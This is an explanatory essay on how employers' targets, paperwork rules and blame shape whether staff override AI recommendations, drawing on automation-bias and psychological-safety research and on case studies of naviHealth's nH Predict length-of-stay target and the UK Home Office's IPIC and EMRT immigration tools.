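# Workplace culture and disagreement with AI recommendations

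## What it means to disagree well with an AI recommendation at work

Many organisations use AI systems that recommend a decision but leave a member of staff to make it. These systems score benefit claims, rank job applicants or mark suspicious patches on scans. Acting against a recommendation is called an override, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that staff override. Staff are there to catch the system's mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on their skill, and partly on what their employer teaches, measures and pays for, and what it blames them for.

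According to *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), managers usually choose the system and staff mostly have no say in whether or how to use it, yet staff keep the final responsibility for each decision. Managers also expect them to work faster and handle more cases than before, while checking suggestions from a model they may only partly understand. The people who bought, built, maintain and use the system all contribute to the outcome, and it can become unclear who is responsible for a particular case. The paper calls this a "responsibility vacuum" and proposes that nobody's responsibility should exceed their power to decide. If that is right, an employer who allows no time for checking a recommendation has a weak case for blaming the worker who accepted it.

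The EU's AI Act requires human oversight to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this safeguard on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed both models equally often. Thirteen of them later joined interviews and workshops. When their own idea of fairness clashed with the company's interests, they put the company first, and they asked for better guidance on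 when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, but their request is reasonable, and few people could say when to override without thinking it through first.

### Two workers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, each with only two possible answers. Ruth and Daniel each work through all the cases, and each overrides the system 10 times.

| | Overrides | AI errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | AI errors let through | Final score |
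|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Ruth | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 96 |
| Daniel | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 82 |

Ruth and Daniel both override 10% of the AI's recommendations, but Ruth ends six points above the AI and Daniel ends eight points below it. Daniel does no better than someone who overrides ten cases at random, because the AI would be wrong in only one of those ten on average.

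When there are two possible answers, overriding the AI improves the odds of being right only if the AI is more likely wrong than right in that case. This condition is hard to meet when the system is right nine times in ten. Workers most often meet it when they have private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI system lacks. Ruth may have spoken to the applicant, for example, or may know that the income on file is two years old. The 90% is an average over all cases, so it is a poor guide to the few cases where she knows something like that.

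Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is more likely to be right than the person, and overriding it otherwise. Overreliance means following AI advice when the person's own judgement would have been better, and underreliance means rejecting advice that was better than their own judgement. Daniel's nine spoiled answers are underreliance. Each of the nine errors he let through is overreliance if he would have got that case right by himself.

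Researchers usually judge a decision to accept or reject AI advice by whether the advice was correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. This approach works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answers, but it is unfair to a worker who makes a sensible decision on the evidence and is wrong through bad luck. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, so the measures are better developed than the evidence about professionals.

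*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a finer method, which records a person's answer before and after they see the advice. Researchers can then distinguish people who replace a wrong answer with a right one, people who keep a wrong answer despite good advice, and people who keep a right answer despite bad advice. An office that shows staff the recommendation from the start has no first answers to compare. If a worker there agrees with the AI, nobody can tell afterwards whether the AI persuaded them, they would have given the same answer anyway, or they agreed without reading the recommendation.

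The override rate is much easier to collect, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review of computer alerts about medication, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. People commonly conclude that the alerts have failed, but *Learning from Disagreement* treats an override as valuable evidence from an expert who knows the patient. Either could be true of a given hospital, and the rate does not show which. Auditors face the same problem when they take frequent corrections as proof that staff are paying attention. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against that inference and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

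The problem gets worse when managers turn the number into a usage target, a goal for how often or how much staff use AI, regardless of the quality of the result. Suppose Ruth and Daniel's manager tells them to follow the system in at least 95 of 100 cases. Each can now override it at most five times. If they use all five and their hit rates stay the same, Ruth falls from 96 to 93 while Daniel rises from 82 to 86. Their average rises from 89 to 89.5. A manager who watched only the average would consider the target a modest success and miss that it had eliminated half of Ruth's useful disagreement.

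Ruth is also not typical, and pairing a person with a good system is not enough by itself to reach 96. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents before companies deploy them, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### From cockpits to forecasts

The study of these errors began with automation in aircraft, ships and control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided them into misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglect of it, often after too many false alarms. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers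 and lost much of the benefit of using them. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. They argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, which means that an organisation can cause its workers' errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Experiments on airline crews made the idea well known, but a study of students is a simpler example. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a simulated flying task in which 80 undergraduates had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Skitka told these students that the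 aid could fail and that their other instruments never would. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

Overall, the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so the students improved on it by less than one event, even though they had flawless instruments in front of them.

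*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) limits automation bias to lapses where the worker had access to evidence against the machine. It separates people who never look at that evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. A reviewer with thirty seconds per file may look the same in the statistics as a complacent one, but needs a different remedy.

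Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than people are. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the basic version, the task was to forecast how well past business school students had done, using data about them. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more rounds. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on this task, and 90–97% larger on a second task about airline passenger numbers. Yet participants who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that made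 the comparison, this clearly held even for people who had seen the model outperform them.

Two features of the 2015 paper's design affect how it applies to a workplace. Participants had to choose whether to use the model for all the paid forecasts, whereas a caseworker can disagree with one recommendation and accept the next. Participants also had the same data as the model, so they had little to gain from trusting themselves, while an experienced nurse or loan officer may know things the model doesn't. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that others cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. They also found that people can prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

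### What people expect to happen to them

"Culture" here means what people expect to happen to them if they disagree with an AI recommendation. They may expect a longer form to fill in, a worse productivity score, a mark against them if the override goes wrong, or thanks. They may also have image concerns, which are worries about what others will infer about their ability or effort from their use or rejection of AI. For example, they may fear seeming stubborn or behind the times if they override a recommendation, or replaceable if they always accept.

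The best-known research on such expectations predates modern AI. Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) starts from her earlier work on medication errors in hospitals. A nurse on one team said that you were "never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake, while a nurse on another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson describes these beliefs as automatic assessments of the "way things are around here". She uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that members can question, disagree or admit error without being punished.

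She then studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She sat in on meetings, interviewed members and surveyed 427 of them, as well as managers outside each team who received its work. Teams whose members felt safer did more of what she calls learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team's learning and 0.60 when the outside managers did. Answers were similar within teams but differed widely between them, so a firm's official values are a poor guide to what a given worker expects.

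In her interviews, a member of the Stain Team, which finished furniture parts, said that when someone points out drips on a part she has just done, she now thanks them and fixes the drips. Under an earlier leader, she and her colleagues would have watched for a mistake by whoever had complained. A member of the Publications Team, which prepared brochures, said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". Better resources do not explain the difference between the teams, because managers kept pulling people off the Stain Team for other jobs.

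Edmondson studied only one company, her data are correlational, and she could not fully separate psychological safety from trust. She also did not study disagreement with a machine. Psychological safety makes it easier to speak, but it would do this for Daniel as much as for Ruth. To disagree well, a team therefore also needs a way to find out who was right.

That leaves three questions to ask of any workplace where people decide on an AI's advice.

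The burden of disagreeing with an AI recommendation depends on how long an override takes, what forms it requires, how it affects the worker's pay and appraisal, and who takes the blame if it fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes it a condition of real oversight that, where an employer measures throughput, overriding doesn't harm a worker's career. This is easy to write into a policy but hard to arrange, because checking takes time.

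To find out whether overriding the AI improves decisions, someone has to learn how cases ended, including those where the worker agreed with the AI. Often some of this information can never be obtained. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never sees whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Ruth's eight corrections help Daniel only if he hears about them and her reasons for them. A team can learn where the AI fails by discussing overrides openly or by training on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. A new version of the system may fail in different cases, so Ruth's sense of when to distrust the AI could begin to mislead her.

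## A health insurer that set staff a target based on the algorithm

Older and disabled Americans can receive Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, through private insurers under Medicare Advantage. When a member leaves hospital after a stroke or a broken hip, the insurer often pays for a stay in a nursing home with daily nursing or therapy, and must decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, leaves much of this work to naviHealth, a company its parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020. naviHealth also works for Humana and many regional insurers. In 2023 its clients covered more than 15 million people, about half of all Medicare Advantage members.

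Much of what the public knows about naviHealth comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, whose series was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. Their four stories from 2023 drew on internal documents and messages, and on interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. The company disputes their account.

### Who decides when the payments stop

naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions, such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The software also takes account of age and living situation, and looks for similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with estimates of the patient's mobility and mental capacity,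 the care they will need, their length of stay and a target discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, the forecast was 16.6 days.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over nH Predict, describes how naviHealth divides the work. Of its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, about 1,500 follow patients through their stays. They use the tool to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. Coordinators can approve more days, but only a medical director can deny coverage. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians.

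On this description, a coordinator is unusually free to override the tool. If nH Predict forecasts 17 days and she thinks the patient needs 24, she can approve the extra week without asking a physician. According to STAT, though, coordinators could only press for more days, and a physician made the final decision. In both accounts the coordinator deals directly with patients and nursing homes, so she is well placed to have private information. She may know, for example, that a man's family can't safely give him intravenous antibiotics at home.

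### What a 1% target allows

According to internal documents STAT obtained, naviHealth set coordinators a 2022 goal of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. This was a strict usage target because it measured how closely stays matched the tool's output.

On a single stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. But the goal applied to the total across a coordinator's patients, so a short stay could make up for a long one. STAT describes a coordinator with 27 patients. If their forecasts averaged 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the new 1% goal would allow about four and a half days, compared with nearly 14 under the 3% goal. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed the new allowance unless other stays were shorter than forecast.

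Some patients need far more than a week. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, Walter's insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called that decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Under the 2023 goal, a coordinator would have needed more than 100 other patients with 17-day forecasts, all leaving exactly on time, to offset three extra weeks for one person.

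Even if the forecasts are right on average, long and short stays among 27 patients will seldom cancel out to within 1% of the forecast total. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, the coordinator keeps every patient for exactly as long as necessary, and patients' needs vary independently around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). The total then has a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27), so she will exceed her allowance of four and a half days about 46% of the time. She would have exceeded the 3% allowance about 37% of the time. The obvious way to hit the target more often is to send people home early.

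A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data. Across many thousands of patients, chance differences largely cancel out, so an excess of more than 1% could be a real sign that stays are running longer than forecast. The figure is a poor test of one person's caseload, yet the documents list it among a coordinator's individual goals.

The 2023 goal also included "short stays", in which patients quickly return to hospital or choose to recover at home. If naviHealth counted these like any other stay, a patient who got worse and returned to hospital on day 5 of a forecast 17-day stay would have improved the coordinator's score by putting her 12 days under the forecast.

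It is also unclear whether the forecasts are right on average. naviHealth could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study of their accuracy. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told the reporters that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some past patients went home because they could not afford to stay, or because their insurance was poor. A forecast based on their stays can accurately predict how long patients usually stay and still be a poor guide to how long a patient needs.

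### What happened to staff who disagreed

The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence of what happened to staff who missed it comes mostly from former employees. They told STAT that coordinators risked discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. They also said that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly departed from the forecast needed retraining, and that naviHealth refused most of their requests for longer stays.

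Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only former coordinator STAT names. naviHealth put her on a performance plan, then fired her in early 2023. She said she was fired for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for missing paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. A colleague who heard about her case might well have become more careful about asking for extra days, though the case doesn't show that missing the target was enough to get someone fired.

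Internal messages from 2021 contain evidence that physicians refused longer stays. In them, employees complained that naviHealth had cut off patients whom they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told staff that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and advised them to keep documenting their cases. A senior clinical manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains physicians to read the whole file. STAT also reports that the physicians, who had the power to deny coverage, deferred to the algorithm when the staff who knew the patients best argued for more time.

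One training document covered disagreement from outside the company. If a nurse at the nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the coordinator was to reply that the forecast came from comparing the patient with similar patients across the country, adjusted for severity. The document then suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the question was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. That is a sensible aim if the coordinator can act on the answer, but a convincing answer made the 1% goal harder for her to meet.

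Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, and a successful appeal was one of the few independent signs that a denial had been wrong. Lynch said her supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high." Another former coordinator said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could begin another review. She said this almost always led to another denial. The company said repeat denials can be justified, for example when a ramp that had been holding up a discharge has been installed. Appeals typically added several days to a stay. If those days counted towards the target, a coordinator's score got worse each time an outside reviewer found that her patient should have stayed longer.

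The coordinators could therefore keep their formal right to approve more care while the target discouraged them from using it. Each day beyond the forecast counted against a coordinator, whether or not the patient needed it. Ruth's overrides are mostly right and Daniel's are mostly wrong, but they would have received the same score for the same number of extra days. Accepting a forecast that was too short did not hurt the score. The other measures that STAT lists from a staff presentation were the number of patients per day and the share of patients seen in person. Neither measured how patients fared, and staff said they didn't always find out. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a penalty for departing from advice, but at naviHealth the penalty was combined with heavy caseloads and refusals by superiors.

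Several former employees thought the tool was useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs, and objected only to how managers applied it. One supported its use because most patients want to go home, where they also run less risk of infection.

### The company's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT it was false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said medical directors make the denials under Medicare's criteria, and nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need. The UnitedHealth Group memorandum gives the example of a coordinator who knows the likely discharge date and can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. The company said the target was one of several measures of performance, that supervisors would look into the reasons if a coordinator missed it, and that they would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

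Much of the spokesperson's reply is compatible with STAT's findings, because a physician can sign every denial while a target influences which cases reach the physician, and when. The reply is less convincing about the target itself, which the spokesperson did not deny. A coordinator who expects to explain herself to a supervisor each time her numbers rise has a reason to keep them down, even if the supervisor is understanding.

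The company had a legitimate reason to watch for long stays. STAT acknowledges that nursing homes have for decades earned more by keeping patients as long as possible, and that some billed Medicare for unnecessary care. An insurer could review a sample of long and short stays and check what happened to the patients. That would cost more than comparing two totals, but it would identify patients who left too early as well as those who left too late.

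naviHealth loosened some of its other rules in November 2023. Until then, staff who handled requests for care before a nursing-home stay began could not approve most requests for people who already lived permanently in a nursing home. They had to send these to a physician. Managers now told them to use more discretion. The company said this followed an internal review and had nothing to do with outside scrutiny. An employee told STAT that managers then asked staff to log their approvals for such residents in a spreadsheet, though a spokesperson knew of no such instruction. If the employee is right, approving care still meant extra paperwork, much as a UK immigration tool asks for reasons only when staff refuse its advice.

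### The Senate, Medicare and the courts

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on its investigation into UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'* summarises the report's figures. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests to approve care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The 2022 rate was about three times the company's refusal rate for all kinds of care.

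These figures are weak evidence about the 1% target. They cover requests for advance approval, whereas the target concerned patients already in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare was also automating its approval process in several ways, so the rise can't be attributed to nH Predict. According to AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*, the investigators recommended regulations to limit the influence of predictive technology on human decisions.

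In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a rule requiring insurers to judge whether care is necessary from the individual patient's circumstances. The rule has applied to coverage since January 2024. Insurers may still use algorithms to assist with decisions, according to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. Under guidance quoted in AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*, they break the rule if an algorithm decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, physician's recommendations or clinical notes. CMS also told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient.

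This rule should help patients like Ken Drost, an 87-year-old described in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. His insurer moved to end his coverage after 16 days, exactly as naviHealth had predicted, when he still needed help to get out of bed. But the rule concerns the grounds for coverage decisions, not targets for average length of stay, so an insurer could arguably keep such a target as long as a physician reviewed each case properly before a denial.

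UnitedHealth filed its memorandum in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that began in November 2023. Lokken was a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate and the other plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they also allege that patients who appeal such denials win more than 90% of the time. Even if that figure is right, it is not the error rate for all denials, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than most.

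In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The plaintiffs then asked for records of how naviHealth evaluates, pays and disciplines its staff. The company objected to handing over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators don't deny care, so their targets could not show that physicians had relied on the tool. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its *Order* (2026). The magistrate judge called documents about the coordinators "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce those dating from November 2017 onwards, but she refused a request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth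 employees.

She did not decide whether the company had used nH Predict to deny coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the documents the company hands over will not be publicly available, so the public may have to wait longer for the coordinators' records.

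## A UK immigration tool that asks for reasons only when it is refused

naviHealth set its coordinators a numerical target tied to an algorithm's forecasts. The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, says it has no targets for how often staff accept or reject the advice of a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It even says it encourages them to reject recommendations that they consider inappropriate. But a caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to justify doing so, and a caseworker who accepts one does not. A small difference in effort like this can change decisions without any manager telling staff to comply.

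### How a recommendation reaches a caseworker

IPIC helps immigration enforcement staff choose which case to work on next and what to consider doing about it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, quotes at length the Home Office's description of the tool to it in *Decision notice* (2024). Home Office staff develop "business rules", each of which recommends a next step when certain conditions are present or absent. To invent an example, a rule might pick out people who have lost their final appeal and have a valid passport on file, and recommend that a caseworker consider arranging their departure. The real rules are mostly secret. Managers can narrow the pool of cases to suit their priorities, and IPIC lists the cases in order.

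A caseworker then accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate or rejects it if not. Accepting it does not start the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

The Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained", meaning that people wrote its rules and it did not learn them from past cases. *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi's (2026) report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among AI deployments in the immigration system. Whether rules are written or learned matters to a caseworker because written rules fail predictably. A written rule makes the same mistake in every case that meets its conditions, and it goes wrong whenever the record is out of date. If the screen shows which rule applied, a caseworker has a fair chance of spotting an exception, such as a passport that has since expired.

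The Home Office and the campaign group Privacy International disagree about how much depends on these recommendations. The Home Office says IPIC does not advise on whether to grant an application, issue removal directions or grant bail, and only suggests which case a caseworker should move towards "some form of conclusion". Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says that the recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal and the denial of services. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a tool that never recommends removing anyone can still determine whose removal an official considers in a given month.

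The order of the list also limits what a caseworker can disagree with. She can reject the recommendation for a case at the top, but if IPIC wrongly leaves a case near the bottom, she has no recommendation to reject and may never open the file. An accept-or-reject button does not protect against this form of automation bias.

### What a written reason costs

Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about IPIC, and combined what it received with material from the legal charity Public Law Project and two law firms. It found that caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that together they discourage proper scrutiny.

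Suppose a caseworker, Priya, thinks that wrongly accepting a recommendation is exactly as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If both choices took the same effort, she would reject any recommendation she thought was more likely wrong than right. But suppose she has to justify each rejection, and dislikes writing a justification one-fifth as much as making a mistake. If a recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong, rejecting it avoids a mistake with probability *p* and causes one with probability 1 − *p*, so the net gain is 2*p* − 1. This outweighs the effort of writing only if 2*p* − 1 > 0.2, or *p* > 0.6, so Priya will accept a recommendation that she thinks is 55% likely to be wrong.

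If ten of her cases this week are like that, she will accept the tool's recommendation in all ten instead of rejecting it. She will make only about one extra mistake on average, because these were close calls. If this were the only effect, requiring a justification would do little harm.

The larger danger is that Priya accepts the recommendation without reading the file. She can arrive at 55% only by reading it, which takes time, and if she finds a problem she also has to write a justification. Accepting at once avoids both tasks. A caseworker with a long list has this incentive even if, as the Home Office states, there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Priya also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If a wrong acceptance could lead to someone's detention and a wrong rejection would only delay a case, she ought to reject some recommendations that are probably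 right.

Asking doctors for a written reason can change what they prescribe. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested this in American primary care practices and reported the results in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). In one version of the trial, when clinicians prescribed antibiotics for a respiratory infection that rarely needs them, the software asked for a written justification to go in the patient's record. Clinicians who left it blank could still prescribe, but the record would note that they had given no justification. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with this prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices with none of the trial's interventions, and the researchers attributed a drop of seven percentage points to the prompt.

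Colleagues could read those justifications, so clinicians may have wanted to avoid embarrassment as well as typing. The trial is still close to the IPIC case, because everyone remained free to choose and the software asked for a reason for only one of the choices. In the trial, that was the choice medical guidelines advised against, whereas the Home Office asked for a reason when caseworkers disagreed with its own tool. The Home Office's approach would be sensible if caseworkers often rejected good recommendations, but neither its statements to the ICO nor Privacy International's summary contains evidence that they do.

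Asking caseworkers why they rejected a recommendation can help the Home Office find faults in the tool. If twenty caseworkers reject the same rule's recommendations because the passport data are out of date, the Home Office can fix the data. But caseworkers who accept a bad recommendation leave no explanation, so the Home Office doesn't learn about the errors they missed. It told one requester that it checks the data and rules every year using a random sample. As it described them, these checks don't cover whether staff were right to accept the tool's recommendations.

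A fairer rule need not add paperwork. Suppose staff reject 10 of every 100 recommendations. The present rule produces ten justifications, all for rejections. If the software instead asked for a justification after a random tenth of all decisions, staff would still write about ten, but on average nine would explain an acceptance and one a rejection. Disagreeing would take no more work than agreeing. The Home Office would learn less about why staff reject recommendations, so it might prefer to sample more than a tenth.

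The longer period for revising a rejection is harder to interpret. It favours the tool by giving staff more opportunity to change a rejection into an acceptance than the reverse. But a hesitant caseworker might also reject a recommendation more readily if she knows she can change her mind next week. The shorter period for revising an acceptance may be the worse problem. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation and then learns that the person is seriously ill, she has less time to correct the decision in IPIC, though she may still be able to stop the action in the main casework system.

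Staff who accept a recommendation must enter it in that system, so accepting creates work too, and a tired caseworker might sometimes find it quicker to write a short justification for refusing it. Data are needed to tell whether the design increases acceptance overall, and they do not appear to be public. Neither the Home Office's statements to the ICO nor Privacy International's summary of its complaint gives the share of recommendations that caseworkers accept.

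An acceptance rate, like an override rate, would not be conclusive by itself. Comparing the rates before and after the Home Office began requiring a justification would be more informative, as would comparing them between rules of different quality. Some agencies make disagreement even harder. For example, a US child welfare hotline required a supervisor's approval for certain overrides.

### A reviewer with two options

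The Home Office uses a related system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), for people on immigration bail who must wear a GPS ankle tag. Every three months, officials review whether tracking is still appropriate. The tool can recommend that someone keep the ankle tag or move to a "non-fitted device", a tracker that is not attached to the body. According to Privacy International, officials can only accept or reject that recommendation.

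If this is right, a reviewer who thinks a person no longer needs any tracking cannot record that in the tool, even by overriding every recommendation. Rejecting the ankle tag implies the other device, and vice versa. An automated "harm score" also sets the minimum time before someone can move off the ankle tag, which leaves the reviewer even less to decide.

In Privacy International's announcement of its complaint, lawyers for affected people said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. An official may have thought hard about the decision, but without written reasons, the person wearing the tag has no reasoning to challenge and a manager has no record for checking whether the review was careful.

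### What the regulator has done

The ICO considered a freedom of information dispute about IPIC in November 2024. A member of the public had asked for the tool's training materials and other documents a year earlier. The Home Office at first refused to provide the training materials, then released redacted user guides in October 2024, after the ICO issued a formal notice requiring it to respond to the investigation. The Home Office argued that people could use the redacted details to make their own cases look like a low priority. The requester replied that knowing what a tool recommends isn't enough to work out how to manipulate it, but the ICO sided with the Home Office.

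In doing so, the ICO accepted the Home Office's account that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff are free to reject them. The ICO was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep documents secret, and did not observe caseworkers or measure how often they disagreed with its recommendations. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the human review works.

Privacy International raised that issue with the ICO on 18 August 2025, in a complaint about both tools. The organisation argues that the human review is inadequate, that the Home Office did not properly assess the risks, and that migrants do not know enough about the tools to challenge them. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in IPIC and EMRT, or at least to make that use lawful.

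The ICO does not appear to have published a decision. Computer Weekly reported in a headline that it was investigating, but Privacy International's page about the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. According to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, Open Rights Group and the Good Law Project threatened the ICO with legal action over its handling of complaints in general, saying it had brushed aside thousands of them.

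In November 2026 the ICO did reprimand the Home Office over a different system, a border watch list called Helios. The case shows how an organisation can make correcting a computer nearly impossible without forbidding it. Before Helios replaced the old system in October 2024, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Under Helios, users could no longer amend records themselves. They had to report an error to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office hadn't set up a dedicated way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it very hard to identify whose record was wrong.

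In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. These officials had noticed errors and were willing to act, so more training in scepticism would not have helped. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) explains that the failings could have led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system for border officers more than a year after the launch.

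### What the law asks of a human reviewer

UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. For example, they can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Privacy International filed its complaint under an older version of the rule, which set stricter limits on when organisations could make such decisions. Both versions raise the question of how much a reviewer must do.

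Under the ICO's long-standing guidance on AI, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it up alongside other relevant factors instead of applying it routinely. According to the Home Office, IPIC's caseworkers have that authority. Establishing whether they weigh up each recommendation would take evidence of how they work in practice, which a user guide cannot provide, even one that urges them to reject bad advice.

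The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* presents its findings on automated hiring. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their tools as only supporting decisions, but the evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in those decisions. To examine IPIC in the same way, the ICO would need to know how long caseworkers spend on each file and how often they reject clearly bad recommendations.

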